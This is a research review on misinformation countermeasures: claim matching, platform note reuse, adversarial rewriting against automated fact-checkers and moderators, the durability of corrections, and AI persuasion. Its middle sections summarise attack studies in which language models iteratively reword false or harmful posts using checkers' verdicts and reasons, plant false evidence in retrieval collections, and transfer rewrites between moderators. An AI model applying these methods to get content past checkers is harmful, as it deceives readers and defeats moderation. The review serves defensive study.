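*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 31 teams matched social media posts to professional fact-checks. The best system placed a correct fact-check in its top ten results for 96% of posts when post and fact-check were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. This measure, success@10, suits a fact-checker who can look through ten suggestions, but an automatic label needs the first one to be correct.

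Systems generally did worse on Polish and Turkish, which were absent from the training data. However, the best system scored lowest in English, at 92%, where it had to search about 145,000 fact-checked claims, and it scored 99% in Thai, where it had to search only 583. The size of the collection may matter as much as the language. The cross-language result is also less general than it sounds, because 44% of the test pairs matched a Hindi post with an English claim. According to *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), most research still covers English or a few other large languages.

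Text matching fails when the claim is in a picture. In the dataset behind the competition, about 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on an image or video. Arora and colleagues had to exclude nearly half of their otherwise suitable claims for this reason.

### How platforms carry a label to copies

Meta's fact-checking programme labels copies of a debunked post automatically, but its crowd-written notes spread to copies more slowly. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, software finds identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, and a note's raters are asked whether it should go on those posts too. Meta adds it if enough of them agree. If this works as described, it partly answers Mündges's complaint that every copy needs a new note. However, Meta does not explain how different a post can be and still count as nearly identical,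 and a note on a Facebook post is not added to copies on Instagram.

On X, contributors can mark a Community Note as being about an image, and the note then appears on other posts with the same image, even if the text is different. Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* reported the company's warning that the matching would "err on the side of precision" and miss some copies. X later extended the feature to video, as Social Media Today reported. ProPublica then examined 2,000 posts on X that repeated debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas war. About 80% had no note, and some debunked images and videos had a note in one post but not in another.

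Arora and colleagues describe X as reusing notes only on matching images and video. A second account that copies a text post word for word therefore seems to start without a note, and its author has no need to reword the claim. Reusing notes on matching text could shorten the wait for one. In the Bluesky study, 48% of the matching posts appeared after X already had a helpful note. For the rest, the median wait for a helpful note was about half a day.

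## How much does feedback from automated checkers help an automated rewriter?

Feedback helps, but most studies that measure its effect separately find that it adds less than a good rewriter achieves by trying several times without it. The gain from feedback also depends on whether the checker returns a bare verdict, a numerical score, a short explanation or full written reasons.

Repeated tries raise the chance of getting a false claim past a checker, even if the rewriter learns nothing from them. If each new wording has a 5% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To measure the value of feedback, an experiment therefore needs a second rewriter with the same number of tries but no feedback, a control that few studies include.

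### A verdict and nothing else

Bethany, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, tested a rewriter that received only the checker's verdict of "true" or "false". GPT-4o rewrote each of 500 political statements that PolitiFact had checked, up to ten times per statement. A rewrite counted as a success if it changed the checker's correct verdict to a wrong one and also passed automated tests of meaning and readability.

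They tested four checkers. Two were academic designs, ICL and Verifact, which the researchers rebuilt with Google search and language models. The other two were public services: ClaimBuster, one of the oldest automated fact-checkers, and Sonar, a commercial model from the search company Perplexity. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Checker | Best older method | Rewriter that ignores its failures | Rewriter that learns from its failures | Its successful rewrites after simplification |
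|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 3.9 | 20.1 | 30.4 | 10.6 |
| Verifact | 2.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 20.8 |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity | 1.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 10.4 |

Bethany and colleagues report an average success rate of 46.92%, against at most 26.56% for older methods. The 26.56% is the best result of any older method on any one checker, and the method that achieved it averaged about 8% across all four. The older methods also need a checker's confidence scores, which these checkers did not supply, so their rewrites had to be developed against a substitute model. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair.

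The rewriter in the third column is a better baseline. It had the same ten tries and stopped when one succeeded, but it did not change its approach after a failure. It averaged 41.4%, so learning from the verdicts added about 5.5 percentage points. The gain was largest against ICL, at ten points, and smallest against ClaimBuster, where there was little left to gain.

ClaimBuster also raises the average, because it often returned "not enough information" for rewritten claims and the experiment counted that as a wrong answer. For a spreader this is only a partial success, since the post avoids a "false" label but is not labeled true. Without ClaimBuster, the average falls to about 30%.

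The checkers were not very accurate even on the original statements. Perplexity did best, with 86.2% correct, but a program that always answered "false" would have done nearly as well, because about 85% of the statements in the full collection are false.

### Simplifying the text before checking it

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and written at roughly a college reading level instead of an eighth-grade one. Bethany and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o put each one into plain language before it went to the checker (results in the last column of the table). The reported reduction of "up to 65.18%" is the relative fall from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL, or about 20 percentage points. The relative reduction on the other three checkers was between 40% and 49%.

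Simplification is a countermeasure that takes little effort, and the results are encouraging, but the researchers applied it only to rewrites that had already succeeded without it. The test therefore shows how well simplification works before the rewriter has a chance to adjust to it.

Simplification could also do harm. GPT-4o had instructions to remove ambiguous qualifiers, but some claims are true only because of their qualifiers. "The council may be planning to sell the library" and "the council is planning to sell the library" need different verdicts. A platform would need to know how often simplification changes the verdict on ordinary posts before using it on all of them.

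### A numerical score

Many older attack programs relied on the checker's estimate of how likely a text is to be false, which is more informative than the verdict alone. The estimate moves a little after each edit, so the program can tell whether it is getting closer to changing the verdict. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, built a program that first practises against one checker and then uses what it has learned on new texts.

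The benefit from feedback was largest in this study. On short factual claims, against a checker built on the language model BERT, the practised program needed about 7 queries per text and succeeded almost every time. Without practice, the same program needed 74 queries and succeeded 86% of the time. The strongest older method needed 147 queries and succeeded 77% of the time.

However, the count of seven queries excludes the edits the program tried while practicing before the test. It went through 3,200 texts twenty times, trying at least five edits per text each time, for a total of at least 320,000. A public service would be unlikely to score that many drafts for one user.

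The benefit also nearly disappeared on long texts. On whole news articles, the practised program fooled the BERT checker 58% of the time, the unpractised one 56% and the older method 97%. Many of the successful texts would also look odd to a reader. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 from a propaganda-detection task and found invented words and ungrammatical sentences.

### Twelve rounds against content moderators

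The study with the most recent models is *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which covers content moderation. Its 5,002 posts came from Chinese platforms and included spam, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and advertising that lures users elsewhere. A language model acting as moderator answered "block" or "pass" with a brief rationale, and the rewriter received both. The rewriter worked on groups of similar posts and could revise its approach to the whole group after each round.

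A rewrite succeeded if the moderator passed it and an automated judge could still recognise the harmful intent. After twelve rounds, rewrites succeeded on average 80.3% of the time against seven leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 91.2% of the time against six versions of three smaller open models. Without any rewriting, the seven leading models missed 38.4% of the posts.

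The 42-point gain combines the effects of rewriting, repeated tries and feedback, because the study did not test a rewriter for twelve rounds without feedback. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, which could happen whether or not the rewriter was learning.

How much feedback helped depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, partly because it refuses such work less often than other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of the unaltered posts and 73.0% of those DeepSeek rewrote. It missed 39.9% when Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did the rewriting, and only 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused, toned the posts down or added warnings.

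The test makes the moderators look weaker than they would on ordinary posts. Every post in the collection had already passed a real platform's moderation before users reported it. In at least one category, advertising, the moderators were also instructed to let a post through when the evidence was unclear.

The 80.3% figure can't be applied to false news. A moderator looks for a type of content, which is often visible in the post, while a fact-checker has to compare a claim with evidence from elsewhere. A gambling advert still works if readers can decode an address, but readers also have to believe a false news claim for it to work. The Chinese writing system and habits on Chinese platforms also affect how people disguise posts there.

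The general pattern probably carries over. A moderator that catches most posts in a one-off test may catch far fewer after several rounds of rewriting.

### Written reasons

*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) compares kinds of feedback most directly. One copy of GPT-4o, the rewriter, inserted believable errors into 431 true stories that NBC News published in March 2024. A second copy, the detector, looked up related news articles, rated each false version for plausibility and explained what seemed wrong. The rewriter then received the most plausible version and the explanation, and the process ran for six rounds.

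The AUC measures the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen true story above a randomly chosen false one, with 100 being a perfect score and 50 no better than guessing. It fell 17.5 points, from 82.4 after the first round to 64.9 after the last. Four other models not used in the rewriting also did worse on the final versions, by 12 to 14 points when they used the same news collection.

Chen and colleagues repeated the first two rounds with poorer feedback to find out what the reasons contributed. A lower AUC means the rewriter did better.

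| Feedback to the rewriter | Detector's AUC after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Scores, plus reasons based on retrieved articles | 76.9 |
| Reasons written without looking anything up | 80.4 |
| Scores only, from a detector that looked things up | 82.0 |
| Scores only, from a detector that did not | 81.1 |

Reasons grounded in evidence therefore helped the rewriter by about five points more than scores alone. By the sixth round, the AUC was 64.9 for the rewriter that saw reasons based on articles and 71.4 for the one that saw reasons without articles. The researchers stopped the score-only versions after two rounds because of the cost, so it is unknown how the five-point gap would have changed in later rounds.

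However, this rewriter did not have to keep any particular false claim. One of the stories was about low turnout in an Iranian parliamentary election. In the first round the rewriter moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector's feedback was that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round the election was back in Iran, and the remaining errors were the day of the vote, the reaction to it and the cause of some earlier protests. The detector rated this version 9.17 out of 10, close to the average for true stories. In the library example, this would be like dropping the claim that the council is selling the library and misreporting its opening hours instead. A spreader who needs people to believe in the sale can't do that, so the experiment probably overstates how much reasons help someone with a fixed message.

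Better evidence also reversed much of the drop in detection performance. When the GPT-4o detector used Google instead of the fixed collection of articles, its AUC on the final versions was 86.1. Separately, human judges with access to Google classified 99% of 100 final-round stories correctly.

### Reasons from a different checker

A rewriter can also practise on one checker and use the results against another. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a rewriter up to ten rounds per claim against a version of GPT-4o with web search, which returned a verdict and a justification. They then submitted the finished rewrites to three other checkers that had given the rewriter no feedback. The test set contained 1,642 claims, about half of them true.

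The accuracy of DEFAME, the most accurate of the three checkers on the original claims, fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. HiSS fell from 77.5% to 61.9% and LEMMA from 66.1% to 51.1%. Guessing would score about 50%, because there were nearly equal numbers of true and false claims. The attack success rates, which count only rewrites that kept the claim's meaning, were 31.4%, 19.5% and 18.8% respectively. Four simple ways of disguising the spelling succeeded at most 12.1% of the time, but they involve no learning or rewriting, so this comparison can't show how much the justifications helped either.

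The stand-in's score fell from 90.5% to 57.4%. Ou and colleagues say it started high because it often found a published fact-check of the claim it was judging. Some of the drop may therefore be a failure of claim matching, in which the search no longer found that fact-check once the claim was rewritten.

Jian and colleagues also found that rewrites a model had developed against one moderator often worked against another. Between 49% and 55% got past the second moderator, compared with 32% to 37% of unaltered posts. This contradicts a 2024 argument by Przybyła and colleagues that such texts work only against the model they were made for. That may have been true of small word swaps aimed at one model's quirks, but it does not hold for whole-sentence rewriting by a language model.

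### Planting evidence instead of rewording

An attacker can also leave the claim as it is and change what the checker finds. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which split a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. The attacker first asked the checker about the claim and read its justification. The researchers then added false passages to the collection of evidence, which held about 820 items per claim on average, and asked again. An attack counted as a success if the verdict flipped between "supported" and "refuted".

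With planted passages equal to 1% of the collection, or about eight per claim, the attack succeeded on 42.4% of claims against DEFAME and 46.0% against InFact. The strongest earlier attack, which did not use justifications, succeeded on 33.5% and 35.8%. Most of the success therefore came from planting evidence rather than from using justifications.

The study reports that justifications improved the attack's success rate by "up to 12.4%", meaning percentage points. The comparison was with a version of the attack that spread its passages evenly instead of using the justification to decide which parts of the claim mattered most.

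| Planted passages, relative to the original collection | InFact, spread evenly | InFact, guided by reasons | DEFAME, spread evenly | DEFAME, guided by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.6 | 46.0 | 34.6 | 42.4 |
| 2% | 52.6 | 54.5 | 43.8 | 52.0 |
| 4% | 55.8 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 58.4 |
| 8% | 56.9 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 63.6 |

The 12.4-point gap on InFact, about 37% more successes in relative terms, occurs at the smallest amount in the table. It shrinks to three points or less once the attacker can plant more. On DEFAME the gap is about eight points at the two smaller amounts and about half that at the largest. These gaps reflect only one of the two uses of the justifications, because the evenly spread version still used them to decide what the false passages should say. Removing that use instead lowered the success rate by 2.6 points on InFact and 1.5 on DEFAME at the 1% level.

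In tests by He, Li and colleagues, a filter that removes suspiciously similar passages cut the attack's success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact, although they describe current defences as ineffective. Rewording the claim before checking it helped much less.

The experiment also made planting easy, because the researchers put the false passages directly into a fixed collection. On the open web, an attacker would have to publish each passage somewhere the checker searches and get it to rank above genuine sources. This is possible on sites that anyone can edit, but the study does not measure how often it would work.

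In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) report that planting evidence in a small checker's training data lowered its F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by up to 46.9%, from 0.28 to 0.15. The evidence used at test time was clean. This was the largest fall in twelve single runs, and the smallest was 1.1%. Their filter recovered 73% to 80% of the loss on the harder of two datasets. The attacker received no feedback, so the study shows that planted evidence can do damage but does not measure how much a checker's reasons help a rewriter.

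### Did the rewrites still make the same claim?

A rewrite that gets past a checker by becoming true, or by making a different claim, is not a successful attack. *AtomEval* (2026) re-examined several families of rewriting methods and concluded that the usual attack success rate can substantially overestimate how well they work, because it counts rewrites that change the claim. It also warns that language models are unreliable at judging whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

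When Ou and colleagues switched off the part of their system that monitors meaning, 43.3% of the rewrites changed the stand-in's verdict, but only 23.1% both changed it and passed the final test of meaning. A study that counted only changed verdicts would have reported nearly double the valid rate. The final test was also fairly loose, because it required only that the rewrite not contradict the original. For example, "the council is planning to sell the library" does not contradict "the council voted to sell the library". People reviewed the rewrites that passed only this looser test.

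Jian and colleagues compared their automated judge with human judgements on 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. People still saw harmful intent in 84% of the rewrites the judge accepted and 77% of those it rejected, so the judge barely separated the two groups. The researchers treat their success rates as a lower bound because the judge rejected many rewrites that people found harmful, but the judge's verdicts are weak support for any exact figure.

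Even people find it hard to judge whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, three annotators agreed perfectly on readability but much less on meaning (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers set strict thresholds in response, and the annotators had rejected none of the 200 sample rewrites that passed. That makes theirs one of the more trustworthy measures here, though a sample of 200 is too small to rule out occasional errors.

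The claims and checkers used also limit what these results show. The fact-checking experiments mostly used short English claims or news items from existing collections. Many of the claims were old enough that fact-checks of them were already online, which can make a checker look better than it would on a new rumour. Most of the checkers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or models of similar age, which are well behind current systems. Newer checkers probably understand reworded claims better, but newer rewriters also write better, and these experiments don't show which has improved more. EvoHarmBench used much newer moderators and still found high success rates, but not on false news.

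### Should a checker publish its reasons?

Written reasons help opponents as well as readers, as the library story showed. He, Li and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and their results and those of Chen and colleagues confirm it. The measured effect is modest, however. AUC fell by about five points after two rounds in one study, and attack success rose by at most 12.4 percentage points in the other.

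The benefits of publishing are harder to quantify. Liu and colleagues argue that justifications make a verdict more transparent, trustworthy and persuasive. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowd-based fact-checking, adds that people are far less likely to trust an automated verdict without an explanation. But *TRUST Agents* (2026) warns that users may rely too much on a checker that seems more accurate than it is, and recommends letting them inspect the evidence behind each output. The four checkers that Bethany and colleagues tested misclassified 14% to 39% of the original statements. Without reasons, neither readers nor the people whose posts were mislabelled could easily tell which verdicts were mistakes.

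Hiding its reasons would also protect a checker less than it seems. The rewriter that saw only verdicts still succeeded almost half the time on average, and the rewriter that practised on a stand-in checker needed no feedback from its targets. A checker that hides its reasons is still vulnerable as long as a similar one publishes them. Reasons may also tell a deliberate liar little, since whoever invented the vote on the library already knows it didn't happen. They are more useful to someone who believes the rumour and wants to keep defending it, or to a program that doesn't know the facts.

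The risk of explaining a verdict also depends on the evidence behind it. An attacker who learns that a verdict relies on the council's official minutes still can't alter them. If the verdict relies on a forum post or a page that anyone can edit, the attacker could drown out or imitate that evidence. Checkers therefore risk less by naming their sources when outsiders can't change them.

A fact-checking organisation gives its reasons once, for a claim that is already public, whereas the rewriter in these experiments received private feedback on draft after draft before anyone else had seen the text. Most of the security problem comes from this repeated private testing. A service can limit how many drafts each user may test and still publish the reasons for its verdicts.

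## Do corrections still work on people when the claim has changed?

Corrections lower belief in the claims they address, but the effect is usually modest and tends to fade within weeks or months. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the effect carries over to a changed version of the claim. Those that come close suggest that it carries over when the two claims are closely related, but hardly at all otherwise.

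### How much a correction changes, and for how long

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, generally show that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong, and the tone of the correction makes little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) write in *Just the Facts* that the effects are typically reliable but modest, and that they often shrink or vanish among people strongly committed to the belief.

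The effect of corrections varies widely between experiments. In one by Porter and colleagues on false beliefs about a vaccine, summarised in the review *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023), fact-checks improved accuracy by 0.41 points on a four-point scale, and changes to their format added only 0.03. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker correction, a short comment from another user under a false post. The 3,000 participants, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, saw real Facebook posts about COVID-19. The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and most of these differences could have been due to chance. A link to a professional fact-check made no clear difference. The effects were smallest in the United Kingdom, where few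 participants believed the false posts to begin with.

The effect of a full fact-check can also disappear quickly. In survey experiments in the United States, Great Britain and Canada during the pandemic, some people read four articles adapted from real fact-checks and others read unrelated articles. Right afterwards, those who had read the fact-checks rated the false claims about 30% less accurate than the others did in the American survey, and about 45% less accurate in the British one. By the next survey, roughly one month later in the United States and two in Britain, the researchers could not detect a lasting effect. Reading the same fact-checks again lowered belief again, but no more than it would have without the earlier reading.

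*Frequent Truth* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment on a related question, whether more frequent correction improves people's general ability to tell true news claims from false ones. Four groups received different amounts of corrective feedback, and the results suggested that more feedback may not help. Political ideology and distrust of fact-checking organisations mattered most. This is weak evidence that frequency never matters, but it agrees with the pandemic surveys.

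If readers have lost the benefit of a fact-check after two months, a spreader can repeat the original claim word for word instead of revising it. Platforms might still label the claim, since claim matching works best on exact copies, but the earlier fact-check would do little to protect readers.

### Why a corrected claim leaves a trace

People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after they have read and understood the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments, which set the pattern for later research, volunteers read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. They later read that the closet had been empty. When asked to explain details such as the smoke, many still mentioned the paint, even though they could recall the correction. They did so less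 when the messages gave another cause, such as arson.

The same thing could happen with the library story. A reader may accept that the council never voted to sell and still see a later cut in opening hours as a step towards a sale. That reader is primed to believe version 2, which mentions only a plan.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes one with 166 people in three groups. The first read the misinformation alone, the second read it with a correction, and the third read only the correction. The second group relied on the misinformation much less than the first, and not detectably more than the third. With about 55 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small lingering effect.

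Repetition also works against corrections, because people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect). *How False Beliefs Form and How to Correct Them* (Fazio, 2022) describes a test of this in daily life. People received five text messages a day for 15 days, saw each statement between one and sixteen times, and rated its truth on day 16. More generally, Fazio finds that repeated statements get higher ratings even when they contradict what people already know. This test repeated individual statements, whereas an adaptive spreader repeats a narrative in changing words, so the test does not show how much three versions of the library story would reinforce one another.

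Researchers once worried that a fact-check, which has to mention the claim it refutes, might spread the claim to new readers and make it feel familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports three experiments with 1,718 people on claims they had not heard before. A week after reading the corrections, participants held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither claim nor correction. The 2023 review lists a contrary result, in which belief in the myth that vaccines cause autism rose over seven days after people saw it beside the facts. The three experiments deserve more weight because they tested the worry directly. A fact-checker can probably restate a variant that few people have seen in order to refute it.

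### Does correcting one claim protect against the next?

A simple, direct test would be to correct "the council voted to sell the library" for one group but not another, then show both groups "the council is planning to sell the library" and compare how much they believe it. Such experiments are rare. Most studies of spillover, the effect of a correction on claims it does not mention, measure belief in other falsehoods about the same broad subject. Those falsehoods usually differ from the corrected claim much more than a revised version does.

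Altay and colleagues corrected four of six false posts. The corrections had no detectable effect on belief in the other two or on people's willingness to share them.

The pandemic surveys had almost the same result. In four of the six rounds in which people read fact-checks, belief in other false claims about COVID-19 did not change measurably, and in the other two it fell by less than 0.05 points on a four-point scale.

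The results were very different for another claim in the surveys, that the Chinese government was covering up a leak from one of its laboratories. None of the four fact-checks targeted this claim, but people who read them became less likely to believe it. In the American and British surveys, belief fell by 0.25 to 0.44 points, more than the average fall for the claims the fact-checks did target. One of the fact-checks refuted the story that the Chinese government had created the virus as a bioweapon. The researchers attributed the fall in belief in the cover-up to the overlap between the two stories, since both accuse China of a role in the outbreak and of hiding it.

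This is probably the closest existing evidence on the library case, because versions 1 and 2 also share a culprit and a motive. It suggests that correcting the claim about the vote would make readers doubt the claim about the plan. But the origin of the virus is still in dispute, so the fact-checks lowered belief in a claim that the evidence had not settled. Readers seem to have applied the verdict to a similar story without asking whether the reasons for it still held. If the council did draw up a plan to sell the library, the same habit would lead them to dismiss a true report.

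The surveys do not show how long this spillover lasted. The direct effects were gone by the next round, so there is little reason to think the spillover lasted longer.

Teaching people common manipulation techniques in advance is one way to avoid relying on the correction of one claim to carry over to another. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people given a full briefing of this kind had an average belief in false claims of 2.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for people without one.

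### Debunks written by software

If an old correction protects only weakly against a new version of a claim, each version needs its own correction, and software can write one much faster than a journalist. In *Beyond Detection*, from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Han, Ma and colleagues compared machine-written debunks with reports from the American fact-checking site Snopes. They collected 448 claims that Snopes had checked between January and June 2025. Their system had several copies of GPT-4o argue for and against each claim, using evidence from Wikipedia, and other copies judge the debate. It reached the right verdict on 349 claims, or 78%.

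The researchers then asked 200 people to judge ten true and ten false claims each. Half saw claims that the system had judged correctly, and the other half saw claims that it had got wrong. The table gives the percentage of claims people judged correctly.

| What people saw | False claims, system right | False claims, system wrong | True claims, system right | True claims, system wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
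| Claim only | 63.6 | 59.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| Machine debunk | 80.4 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 52.0 |
| Snopes report | 85.6 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| Both | 88.0 | 68.0 | 92.4 | 75.6 |

The system's debunks worked nearly as well as those from Snopes when it was right, but it also persuaded people when it was wrong. Belief in false claims that it had called true rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and people became more willing to share them. The Snopes report only partly reversed the effect on belief. People who saw both explanations judged 68.0% of these false claims correctly, compared with 81.2% for those who saw only the Snopes report. The system misled people even though the researchers had warned them that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and had offered bonuses for accuracy.

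The system misjudged 49 of the 252 false claims. Combining that error rate with the table gives a rough estimate of the system's overall effect. If the claims people saw were typical, readers with a machine debunk would judge about 73% of all the false claims correctly, compared with 63% with no help and 85% with Snopes. The machine debunk would therefore give a little under half the benefit of the Snopes report. With 25 people in each group, these figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

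By the same arithmetic, a rewriter could erase the benefit of the machine debunks on false claims if it made the system misjudge about half of those claims. The rewriter that Bethany and colleagues tested overturned, on average, nearly half of the correct verdicts of the systems it targeted, though some of those became "not enough information" rather than "true".

Han and colleagues also gave people ten new claims with no explanations. People classified 81.6% of the new false claims correctly if they had read machine debunks earlier, 84.8% if they had read Snopes reports, and 73.2% if they had read neither. The explanations may have taught people something they could use on other claims, at least for the next few minutes.

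A longer study points the other way. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged news headlines with pictures and discussed them with a chatbot. Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by week four their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The sample was small and the items changed between sessions, so harder items might explain part of the fall. The format may also explain why the studies differ, since Rani and colleagues' chatbot steered people towards an answer, while the other participants were given explanations to read.

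Unlike a published fact-check, a chatbot can answer the version of a story that a particular person believes. Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons, and an AI model argued against it. In the second experiment, their average belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. A single tailored message, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

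Most of the drop in belief came from the evidence the AI presented. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

Answering someone's specific reasons can also weaken their broader belief. When some participants rated a more general statement of their theory, without the particular evidence they had cited, their belief still fell by 13.3 points. But this usually does not reverse the belief. In the second experiment, average belief after the conversation was still 65.9, on the believing side of the scale, and 23% of those who had started as believers ended as disbelievers. The participants were also paid volunteers who read the replies. A model also has much less evidence to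 draw on for a new rumour about a town library than for an old conspiracy theory.

### How persuasive is AI on the other side?

People who spread misinformation can use the same technology. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy questions. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In a separate test, the AI models increased charitable donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

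The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A fact-check that refutes one claim would leave the persuader about 36 others to support the same narrative.

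When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

The conditions were also unusually favourable, because participants spent a median of 14 minutes in a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday exposure. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny fraction of the usual spread between people's views, and the margin of error includes zero. The effect did not clearly grow over time, and Velez and colleagues compare it to the effect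 of campaign advertisements. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

An adaptive misinformation system that publishes short posts probably influences each reader even less than that chatbot, which had eight weeks of private conversations. Its posts can reach many more people, though. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. For mass persuasion, a revision that keeps a post visible may therefore matter more than one that makes it more convincing.

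### Chatbots as a second audience

People now ask chatbots whether claims are true, so if a chatbot wrongly confirms a false claim, readers can receive it in what looks like a neutral answer. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 4,800 false claims made by distorting real news articles. Each claim came with fabricated evidence that was hard to refute, such as invented expert statements. The models rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 5.

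The models were sceptical without evidence, but their ratings rose by 93.0% on average when they were given it. GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. The evidence also changed 29% of the advice GPT-5 gave on 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and the new advice was often riskier.

Some of this movement is reasonable. Human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and a model with only its memory and a convincing document to go on should give the document some weight. A chatbot with web search could look for contradicting sources, but the experiments on planted evidence showed that an attacker may have tampered with those too. The seven models are older than the ones in most current chatbots, but their results do not suggest that more capable models resist this better, since GPT-5's ratings rose by more than the average.

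Wan and colleagues then added a warning about the probable intent behind the evidence. The warning lowered the models' ratings of the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on which model wrote it and which read it. These figures cover only fabricated evidence, so they do not show how often such a warning would make a model distrust a genuine source.

Corrections also work only partly on AI models. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes simulated networks of AI agents that exchange messages and search a shared web. Across ten models, agents adopted false claims and could keep them after the agent that invented the claims stopped posting. Countermeasures reduced the rate of false belief from 84.4% to 27.8%. Refutations of the specific claim and platform corrections worked better than general precautions, but none of these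 measures eliminated false beliefs.

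## Have real influence operations adapted to fact-checks?

Influence operations adapt mostly by changing their accounts, platforms and subjects. Investigators have published very little evidence of operators rewriting a refuted claim to get around a fact-check, and none of the recent cases shows a program doing this without people.

No single source gives a complete and reliable account of an influence operation. Outside investigators see its posts and emails but rarely learn the reasons for a change. AI companies can read what an operator asked their models to do, but they usually lose track of the material once it leaves their platforms. Leaked company documents can describe a complete system, but a firm has reasons to exaggerate what it sells.

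### An operation that asks for fact-checks

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that sends its own fakes to fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Its operators make a fake photo, video or screenshot and post it on Telegram, X and websites they control to make it look widespread. Then they email newsrooms or tag them on X with links to those posts. A fact-checker who takes the request seriously may spend hours on a claim that had hardly any real audience. If the fact-checker publishes a debunk, its readers see the claim too.

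The news agency AFP and the group Antibot4Navalny had already described the part of the campaign on X, under the name Matryoshka. *Operation Overload*, a 2024 report by the Finnish company CheckFirst, showed that the campaign was much larger. More than 20 fact-checking organisations shared messages they had received, and CheckFirst counted over 800 targeted organisations, nearly 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails. It also found over 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the fakes, and concluded that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months.

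That conclusion is only partly convincing. The 250 articles show that the operation took up a lot of fact-checkers' time, but not that the debunks spread false beliefs. The experiments on corrections of unfamiliar claims found no such effect.

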